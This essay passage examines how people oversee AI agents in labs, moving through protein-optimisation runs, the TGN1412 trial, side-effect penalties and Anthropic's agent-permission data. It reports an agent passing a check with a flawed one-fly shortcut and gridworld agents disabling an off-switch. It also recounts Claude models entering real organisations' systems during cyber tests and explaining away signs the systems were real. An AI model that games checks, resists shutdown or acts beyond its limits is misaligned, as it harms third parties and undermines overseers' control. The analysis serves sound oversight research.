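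OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 the more measurable goal of making protein more cheaply. They used cell-free synthesis, in which the protein-making parts of cells work in a tube without living cells. The model designed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the results informed the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Che, Thavarajah and colleagues, reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best method and 27% more protein per litre. These figures imply that a litre of the mixture costs about 24% less (0.60 × 1.27 ≈ 0.76), so the saving per gram came from both cheaper ingredients and a higher yield.

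The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, or around 600 a day, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The laboratory could measure the protein directly, so the agent was not relying on a distant proxy. But the best result of such a large search is partly luck. If all 36,000 mixtures were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the highest-scoring one would appear about 21% better than average. Real mixtures differ, so luck accounts for only part of the winner's lead, but one measurement can't show how much.

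The remedy is to make the winning mixture several more times and measure it next to the old one under the same conditions. This comparison matters because the previous benchmark came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, and two laboratories may get different yields from the same recipe.

Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal". That opinion carries some weight because the system beat Jewett's own benchmark, but it is not a second measurement. Another laboratory should be able to check the result fairly easily by mixing and testing the winning recipe without an AI agent or a robot, provided it could get comparable ingredients. Replicating AutoDNA's week-long run would take much more work.

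### One fly in place of the group

A known answer is not always enough to show that an agent did the work properly. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success.

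The team reviewed the agent's steps and found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The fly happened to be close to the average, so the researchers called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies slow down by 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, which is also the result for the third fly. An agent that used only the third fly would pass the test, but on another set of videos it might pick a fly like the first and report 1. Its answer would also not show how much the flies differ.

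A reproduction would have missed this shortcut, but a process audit exposed it. A wrong method can easily produce one average within the permitted range, whereas the whole sentence in AutoDNA would be practically impossible to recover by accident. Auditors therefore need to examine the steps more closely when the known answer is less specific.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people need to know enough about what it can do and how it tends to fail. They also need to observe what it is doing in a form they can understand. Finally, they need control over its tools, data and permitted actions, and the ability to intervene in time.

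In their view, companies focus too much on intervention and neglect the knowledge and observation that make it useful. A pause button doesn't help somebody who can't tell when to press it. This supports Manheim and Homewood's objection to approvals that leave no room for judgement, and adds evidence of how hard that judgement can be. In one test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the 7,230-word log at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. Reviewing AutoDNA's 9,365 steps at just ten seconds each would take 26 hours.

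Better agents don't necessarily make oversight easier, because people pay less attention to a system that nearly always works. Passi and Singh warn that the person in the loop may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

They mainly recommend sharing the responsibility. Companies that build agents should let a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. These companies should also offer clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and show the few signs that matter most for the task instead of a stream of raw data. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or false.

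Before anything goes wrong, organisations that use agents should secure access to the logs and the right to an independent review. They should decide who may stop a run or demand a repeat, and give those people the training and time to do it. Approval rules for software agents raise many of the same questions, but a physical laboratory also needs someone who can recognise a failed control.

It is harder to decide how much to tell the agent in advance. The fly researchers compared short prompts, which gave little more than the goal and the data, with long prompts that explained the method. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Long prompts also take experts time to write, and if the prompt contains the whole method, success is little evidence that the agent could have chosen a sound method itself. This last point matters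 less to a laboratory that only wants a correct result. Such a laboratory can reasonably specify any step where a shortcut would do damage.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows what failures look like, but not how common they are or how many their recommendations would prevent. People who are shown only a few important signs may also miss faults. Ryo's check of the legs, for example, would not have caught the shifted video frames. A laboratory could check such signs on every run and fully audit a random sample. If 5% of runs had a detectable fault, auditing 20 runs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty run, and auditing 60 would have a 95% chance.

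## The TGN1412 drug trial and the value of waiting before an irreversible step

An audit is most useful when it finds a fault while people can still undo the consequences. In the first trial of a drug in humans, nobody can take back a dose once it is in the blood. In London in March 2006, staff at a commercial trials unit gave the new antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men within an hour, and the first symptoms appeared at about the time of the last dose. A laboratory is in the same position when its AI agent keeps acting on a result that nobody has verified.

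### Six doses in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a molecule on the immune system's T cells, and activates them directly. In animals, it had mainly increased the number of T cells that restrain immune reactions, with no sign of harm.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) is an account of the trial by the doctors who later treated the men. Eight volunteers took part, two of whom received a placebo. From 8 a.m. on 13 March, staff began a new infusion every ten minutes, each lasting three to six minutes. The sixth man to get the drug received it at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007).

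| Time after a man's own dose | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 minutes | Severe headache in five of the six |
| 57 to 95 minutes | Back pain in all six |
| 3.5 to 4.7 hours | Drop in blood pressure in all six |
| 8 hours | An outside laboratory analysed blood samples |
| 12 to 16 hours | Transfer to intensive care |

The first headache therefore can't have come before about 8:50, ten minutes before the last dose. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. The men's lungs and kidneys began to fail, and all six needed dialysis. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, the NZ Herald reported.

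If the staff had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have seen that the first man had a severe headache and back pain before they dosed anyone else. Those symptoms might not have persuaded them to stop. If they had waited five hours, they would also have seen his blood pressure drop, and the other five men would very probably have escaped harm.

The trial's plan included blood tests, but the men were dosed too quickly for the tests to protect any of them. The median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, rose from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour. The first man reached the one-hour mark just as the sixth got his dose, so even an instant test would have come too late. The outside laboratory analysed samples eight hours after the infusions, as the plan specified, and the doctors didn't have the results while the men were deteriorating.

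### An unpredicted reaction and a ten-minute gap

The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, and an ethics committee had both approved the plan to dose eight people within two hours. The Royal Statistical Society's working party found that the MHRA had not questioned the interval between volunteers or the time it would take to get the immune results. The ethics committee had not questioned the two-hour schedule either. Both had reason to, because the application discussed a cytokine storm. An immunologist writing on the sponsor's notepaper called the risk low but did not rule it out, and promised close monitoring. The volunteers' information sheet said that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons", which suggests that nobody had chosen the interval to leave time for a reaction to appear.

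After investigating, the MHRA blamed an "unpredicted biological action" of the drug and found no fault with how it was made or administered (Day, 2006, *Agency criticises drug trial*). Critics said the staff should have dosed one volunteer at a time, but the agency defended dosing everybody within two hours (BioEdge, *DRUG WAS CULPRIT, NOT TRIAL DESIGN, SAYS REPORT*).

There is good evidence that the reaction was hard to predict. The animal tests relied on monkeys, which turned out to be a bad proxy for the human response. NIBSC, a British laboratory that tests biological medicines, later developed a test that showed a violent response in human blood cells but not in monkey cells, and concluded that monkey studies could never have predicted the disaster. However, according to *TGN1412*, a later review of the case, a low-level release of cytokines in monkeys should have prompted more caution.

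But the MHRA's finding doesn't answer the critics. Dosing one volunteer first limits the harm from reactions that nobody predicted, so the precaution is more valuable when predictions are less reliable.

The government also appointed an Expert Scientific Group, led by molecular medicine professor Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations. PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I* (2006) reports the group's provisional conclusion that the animal and laboratory studies had met the formal requirements but failed to predict a safe dose. The group wanted researchers to consider starting from the smallest dose likely to have a biological effect, instead of relying on the largest dose that did not harm animals. It also recommended that trials like this one give the first dose to a single person and leave enough time for a reaction to develop, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter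 safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*.

The statisticians wanted every plan to justify the interval between volunteers and to state how long each safety-related laboratory result would take to arrive. A reviewer can then compare the two times and see whether the results will arrive in time to stop the next dose.

### One volunteer first

The European Medicines Agency published its first guideline on such trials in 2007, partly in response to the London disaster, as the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials notes. The agency revised it after a volunteer died in a French drug trial in 2016. The current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), sets out a sequence of stages:

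1. Staff give the drug to one person. They may give a placebo to a second person at the same time, so that nobody knows who received which.
2. They watch for reactions for a period fixed in the plan, then review all the data before dosing the rest of the group.
3. They review the whole group's results before another group receives a higher dose.
4. They stop dosing immediately if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones.

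The plan can allow researchers to lengthen a review, but they need a formal amendment to shorten one. This makes it harder for a team in a hurry to drop the precaution halfway through.

The guideline doesn't fix the length of the wait, because some drugs act within minutes and others take days. The London trial was planned for 32 volunteers in four groups of eight, so a 24-hour wait after the first dose in each group would have added four days in all. Dosing each volunteer on a separate day would have added seven days per group, or 28 in total. Reviews between groups would take more time.

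A wait like this can't protect people from harm that appears after it ends. The guideline gives the example of a plan that requires 48 hours of safety data, followed by a serious event on day seven. It recommends that reviewers re-examine all the earlier groups at every later review, which limits the number of people exposed but can't help those who have already received the drug.

Colin Dollery, who co-chaired an industry task force on the trial, pointed out that researchers had run tens of thousands of such trials without a major incident. When incidents are this rare, a rule requiring a wait in every trial causes a lot of delay for each injury it prevents. Suppose one first trial in 10,000 would injure a group of six, and a four-day wait would spare five of them. The rule would add 40,000 days of delay across all the trials, or 8,000 days for each person spared. The Royal Statistical Society's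 working party would allow simultaneous dosing if researchers can show that the risk is low enough. If regulators could identify the riskiest tenth of trials beforehand and require the wait only for those, the delay would fall to 800 days per person spared, provided the harmful trial was among them. TGN1412 would have been in that tenth, since it was a new kind of antibody that stimulated the immune system directly.

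### Option value

Economists have worked out why waiting can be valuable even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land now or decide later, when more is known about what the land is worth. Only the decision to build can't be reversed later. A comparison of average benefits ignores this and makes building look better than it is. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry similarly concluded that anyone who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, which he called the irreversibility effect.

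Suppose an action brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 120 with probability 0.4. Waiting for a reliable verdict brings a loss of 20, and if the verdict is bad, people don't act.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait for the verdict | 0.6 × 100 − 20 | 40 |
| Try a sixth of the action first, then wait | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 − 20 | 32 |
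| Act now and undo a bad result, for a total loss of 35 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 35 | 46 |

Waiting has an expected value 28 higher than acting now, because it avoids an expected loss of 48 and loses only 20. Acting now still has a positive expected value, so someone who doesn't compare it with waiting would go ahead. If people can undo a bad result for a total loss of 35, acting first becomes the best choice, because its expected loss falls to 14, which is less than the 20 lost by waiting.

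The third row resembles the drug trial. Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns more just by waiting, but postponing every dose of TGN1412 would have revealed nothing about how people react to it, so somebody had to take it first. If one person in six does, a bad drug causes a sixth of the loss, or 20, before the others get it. That is worse than finding out without harming anyone, but much better than dosing all six at once.

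The table assumes that the verdict is always right. Suppose instead that it comes from a reviewer who passes 90% of good actions and 60% of bad ones, the rates in the earlier comparison of review and replication. Waiting is then worth 0.54 × 100 − 0.24 × 120 − 20, or about 5, where 20 is the loss from waiting, compared with 12 for acting immediately. Waiting for a replication that passes 80% of good actions and 5% of bad ones is worth about 26, with the same loss from waiting. A long wait for a weak check can therefore be worse than no wait. Here, review is worth waiting for only if the loss from waiting is less than about 13.

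### The undo window

The last row of the table depends on people finding the mistake in time. The undo window is the time during which they can still reverse an action. If the verification delay is longer than the undo window, the action is irreversible in practice, even if it would have been easy to undo at first.

Suppose an agent replaces a table of measurements with a corrected version, and the laboratory keeps each nightly backup for 30 days. On day 45 a biologist discovers that the correction was wrong. The oldest remaining backup dates from day 15, so every copy contains the wrong table. On day 29 the biologist could have restored the original in minutes. In terms of the earlier example, the laboratory thought its choice was worth 46 when it was worth 12.

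Acting first can be worse than waiting even when the average delay is shorter than the window for undoing a step. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days, and the window is 30 days. About 22% of verdicts will arrive too late. The laboratory can then undo only 78% of its bad results and suffers the full loss of 120 from the others, so acting first is worth about 38, slightly less than the 40 from waiting. If it keeps backups for 60 days, it will catch 95% in time, and acting first is worth about 44.

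Storing backups for another month usually costs little, and it would be better still for the laboratory to keep the old version until the result arrives. A-Lab's builders could re-analyse its diffraction patterns two years later because they still had them. But actions also tend to become harder to undo while the laboratory waits. If an agent takes 20 dependent steps a day, it will have built 900 steps on the wrong table by day 45, and restoring the table from a backup won't correct those steps.

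In the London trial, each infusion took only three to six minutes, and the first headache came at least 50 minutes after a dose, when it was too late to stop it. The European guideline suggests infusing intravenous drugs slowly, so that staff have more time to stop the infusion if something goes wrong. This helps only if the reaction begins before the infusion ends.

### Relative reachability

A laboratory can forbid an agent to delete backups only if somebody has thought of that danger. Alignment researchers have therefore tried to give agents a general preference for actions that keep options open. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, it has no reason to avoid breaking things on the way.

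Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

*total reward = task reward − β × d*

Here *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing, and *β* sets how much this matters. For relative reachability,

*d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0)*

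The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x* of the world. *R(now; x)* measures how easily the agent can get from the present state to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, smaller if reaching *x* takes many steps, and 0 if *x* is unreachable. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterward.

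A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can restore the starting state, fails here. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't recreate the exact starting position. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

Relative reachability also measures how much is lost. Suppose the world has 20 states, all reachable from the baseline. After the push to the right, 16 are still reachable, so the penalty is 4/20, or 0.2. After the push into the corner, only five are, so the penalty is 0.75. If the safe route loses two more points in movement and the penalty is applied once, the agent will choose the safe route when the difference between the penalties, 0.55, times *β* exceeds 2. This requires a *β* above about 3.6. In the actual experiment, agents with this penalty performed almost perfectly, while agents with the simpler penalty or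 none pushed the box into the corner.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline turned out to be hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people want. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt because the customer would have eaten it, which cannot be undone.

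The second candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the customer alone, but another problem appears. If the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, the intact vase counts as a deviation, because it would have broken without the agent. So the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

A third baseline, called stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It solved both problems in the tests if the agent also looked ahead to delayed effects. But doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no extra damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. A similar loophole would exist for an agent that has to feed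 a cell culture every few hours. The cells would die if it did nothing, so it might not be penalized for a careless act that kills them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the likelihood that designers will give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal requires. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

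*penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|*

*adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale*

*Qᵢ* is the most reward the agent could collect from now on if it took the action and then pursued extra goal *i*. The scale is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ* values for doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are three extra goals, and doing nothing leaves the agent able to score 10, 6 and 4 on them, a total of 20. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could score only 5, 6 and 1. The changes add up to 8, so the penalty is 8/20, or 0.4. After pushing the crate aside, it could score 9, 6 and 4, for a penalty of 0.05. With *λ* at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.27 for pushing the crate into the corner and 0.03 for pushing it aside, out of a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so it takes the longer route.

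The extra goals don't have to resemble the right one. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that as few as five could be enough. An action that closes off many options tends to make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have chosen.

Unlike standard relative reachability, this penalty also applies to gains. Turner and colleagues explain why with a gridworld in which the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch keeps the agent running, which increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, and relative reachability failed the test. Attainable utility preservation passed it and four others, but only when the agent could plan several steps ahead. With a simpler version that compared single steps, the penalty missed most of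 the delayed effect and the agent disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the same baseline and also penalizes gains.

### The price of caution

Penalising gains also discourages useful change. If a laboratory agent develops a measurement that makes many new experiments possible, it receives the same penalty as it would for making as many impossible. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection. Penalising only losses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some useful tasks require irreversible steps. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

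Somebody therefore has to choose *β* or *λ* well. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with *λ* above 1 never entered the goal square. Entering it ended the run, so the agent could no longer achieve the extra goals. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the adjusted reward was 1 − *λ*, which is negative. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible in a simulation, but in a laboratory with slow results, people may need weeks after each adjustment to find out whether the agent is now too bold.

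Relative reachability is also impractical to calculate exactly outside small worlds. It compares every pair of states, which requires 400 comparisons for a world of 20 states and a trillion for a world of a million states. Attainable utility preservation avoids this calculation, but the agent still has to estimate what it could achieve after each action.

That estimate is the more basic difficulty when feedback is slow. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' tests had perfect models of their gridworlds. A planner that relied on the animal data for TGN1412 would have predicted that the six healthy men would still be able to do everything they could do before, so it would have assigned the infusions almost no penalty. The penalties protect against a badly chosen goal much better than against a wrong belief about what an action will do.

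Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to agents based on language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each proposed action and a safe default, and these scores replace the calculation of attainable rewards. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The system also sets *λ* itself, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one, until the share of bad outcomes is close to a target that people choose. In one text-based adventure game, where the system learned the outcome immediately after each move, the agent committed ethical violations in 10.9% of moves with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty.

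Overman and Bayati prove that the method still works with delayed feedback. If outcomes arrive up to *D* decisions late, the delay adds at most about *D/t* to the guaranteed limit on the share of bad outcomes after *t* decisions. This term shrinks toward zero, but with slow experiments that can take years. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day and waits 30 days for each outcome has a *D* of 600, so it would need about 60,000 decisions, or more than eight years, to bring the term down to one percentage point. This is a worst case, and the actual share of bad outcomes could be much lower.

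The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for rare catastrophes. People can often tell that an action is irreversible without predicting its effects. Everyone at the London trial knew that they couldn't remove TGN1412 after giving it to a volunteer, even though nobody knew what it would do. Some permission systems for AI agents now require a wait before any irreversible step, and applying that rule only requires knowing that the step can't be undone.

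## How much autonomy AI agents are given, and actions that could not be undone

A rule that makes an agent wait before every irreversible step causes little delay if such steps are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents running on the company's Claude models take such steps. The study covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action through an outside tool, such as running a program, changing a file or sending a message.

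### One irreversible action in 125

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the customers' data themselves, so they had Claude rate each tool call using context that included the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude rated 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of all calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

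At that rate, an agent that takes 20 steps a day for 30 days would take about five irreversible steps out of 600. Those five could account for most of the risk. Suppose that 1% of all actions are mistakes, and that a reversible mistake costs $10 to fix and an irreversible one costs $10,000. In 1,000 actions, the 992 reversible ones would have an expected cost of about $99 and the eight irreversible ones $800, or 89% of the total. If an irreversible mistake costs only $100, the share drops to 7%. A sent email can't be recalled, but most emails do no harm, so permission rules have to be based on how much harm an action could do as well as whether it can be undone.

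Claude scored the possible harm separately, from 1 to 10. Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals around laboratories was one of the riskiest groups of actions. It averaged 4.8, slightly more than retrieving patients' medical records. The agents handling the chemicals had little autonomy and mostly seemed to be following explicit instructions.

The 0.8% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. If just 1% of the calls that Claude rated as reversible were irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than twice the published figure. The study also looked at each call separately, because Anthropic can't reliably link customers' calls into sessions. Overwriting a table is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting an old backup may look harmless, but together they destroy the data. Claude also couldn't always tell whether an action took place in the real world or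 in a test.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. When Anthropic checked some of the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be screening a message from a person who isn't directing it. The 73% is also an average, so it doesn't show how often people were involved in the irreversible actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

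### From approving to watching

At the time of the study, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users to approve each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn, which is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping, typically lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

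Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. This fits both trends, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who approve every step have less reason to interrupt. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt, but nobody has established that it stops at the right moments.

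Watching an agent works best when its mistakes show quickly. People most often said they interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A biologist can stop an agent that is running the wrong program, but has no reason to interrupt over a false result that will look normal for another 14 days.

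### The rules developers state

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, describes how the company tries to keep people in control. Users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". They might let Claude read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation, which it could not take back. Because people stop paying attention to repeated requests, Claude Code has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. In training, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which guides this training, likewise favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed".

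Anthropic deals with reversibility more directly in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that would cause irreversible loss, weaken security or affect systems the user hasn't marked as trusted. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program. The agent starts deleting branches on a shared server, which auto mode would block because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

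Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Under the draft, its AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must count any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, so it is too early to know how well models will follow it. The company planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

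### Three permission schemes and their cost in attention

People can approve each action, approve a plan, or let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a contained environment meant to keep it away from anything valuable. The table compares these three options for a run of 600 actions.

| Scheme | Human attention per run (invented numbers) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 600 approvals at 10 seconds each, or 100 minutes | People stop reading the requests |
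| Approve a plan | One careful reading, or 15 minutes | The agent meets situations the plan didn't cover |
| Act freely in a contained environment | Four hours of set-up shared by 20 runs, or 12 minutes | The environment may not be sealed |

Having a person approve each action takes the most time and may still protect people poorly. Users approve 97% of such requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most actions are harmless. To test whether users would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

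The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a scientist protecting a sample. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode. But neither point explains why testers refused less often as they received more requests. Many users also avoid the requests altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for everything can therefore lead to less supervision than a less strict rule.

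People seem to read plans more carefully, since they reject 39% of them, though some rejections presumably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan. When results are slow, the later steps of a plan also depend on results that nobody has yet. A biologist can approve a plan to test 40 additives and continue with the best, but can't judge in advance the growth medium that the agent will design around that additive. Listing the irreversible steps in the plan and requiring separate approval for each can solve part of this problem. Five such steps, at two minutes each, would add ten minutes to the 15.

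In a contained environment, nobody has to approve anything during the run. But Anthropic acknowledges that people have to configure the environment for each new capability, and that a task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Research agents often need to search the literature, and a robot laboratory uses real samples, so containment suits simulations and data analysis better than bench work. People also have to check whatever leaves the environment.

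### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had given some of its models internet access during tests of how well they could break into computer systems. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards it needs. Each test asked a model to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's system, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the environment, knew at the time that the connection was open.

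Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The company had found six such runs among 141,006. In August it found another incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It published an assessment of all four incidents on 9 September. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

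The effects varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it, and through one of them the model got into a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted a user's account.
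- An unreleased research model entered another company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed the settings of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

Removing the package protected other systems but couldn't undo what it had done on the first 15. Deleting the copied data would prevent further use of that copy, but the company's users had still lost their privacy. The company might be able to restore the deleted account from a backup if it noticed in time. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't notify anyone until 27 July. An organisation that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a record deleted in April only until May.

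### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models' written reasoning often described their surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

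The evidence of bias is clearest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly said the systems were real after only about 1 in every 100 actions. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

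The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. Telling it outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

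Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. When researchers added a note from the operator forbidding access, the model left the company alone in every replay. Microsoft's rule about failing a task might not have helped here, because nobody had told the model which systems were off limits and it did not think it was breaking a rule.

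A model also needs a way to abandon a task it can't complete. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to end the test. Another misconfiguration blocked the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. The research model had also lost its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When researchers replayed that run and gave the model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the loss. Without this option, its decision to stop seems to have been lucky, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had recognised the real company.

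Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was an instruction to stay within the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading the instruction. An approved plan may therefore have much less influence on an agent as a month-long experiment goes on, and it would be safer to repeat the limits just before each irreversible step.

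Anthropic judged its own models and used other AI models to classify much of the evidence. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. METR may disagree about why the models carried on, but the effects on other people's systems would be the same whether the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation or had talked themselves into believing it.

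### Reversibility depends on the actual surroundings

The same command can delete a record from a simulated database, which staff can restart, or from a live one, where the loss may be permanent. The command doesn't show which database is live. In a laboratory, a technician might tell an agent that a robot is doing a practice run with water when someone has actually loaded it with the last of a patient's cells. The agent's plan and log would look the same either way, so somebody has to look at the robot to see what it contains.

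The cybersecurity tests show how an operator's mistake can mislead an agent. Anthropic was wrong about the environment and put the error in the prompt, and the models interpreted what they found in light of it. If an agent's judgement relies on the operator's description, its agreement that an action is safe adds little evidence, because both can be wrong for the same reason.

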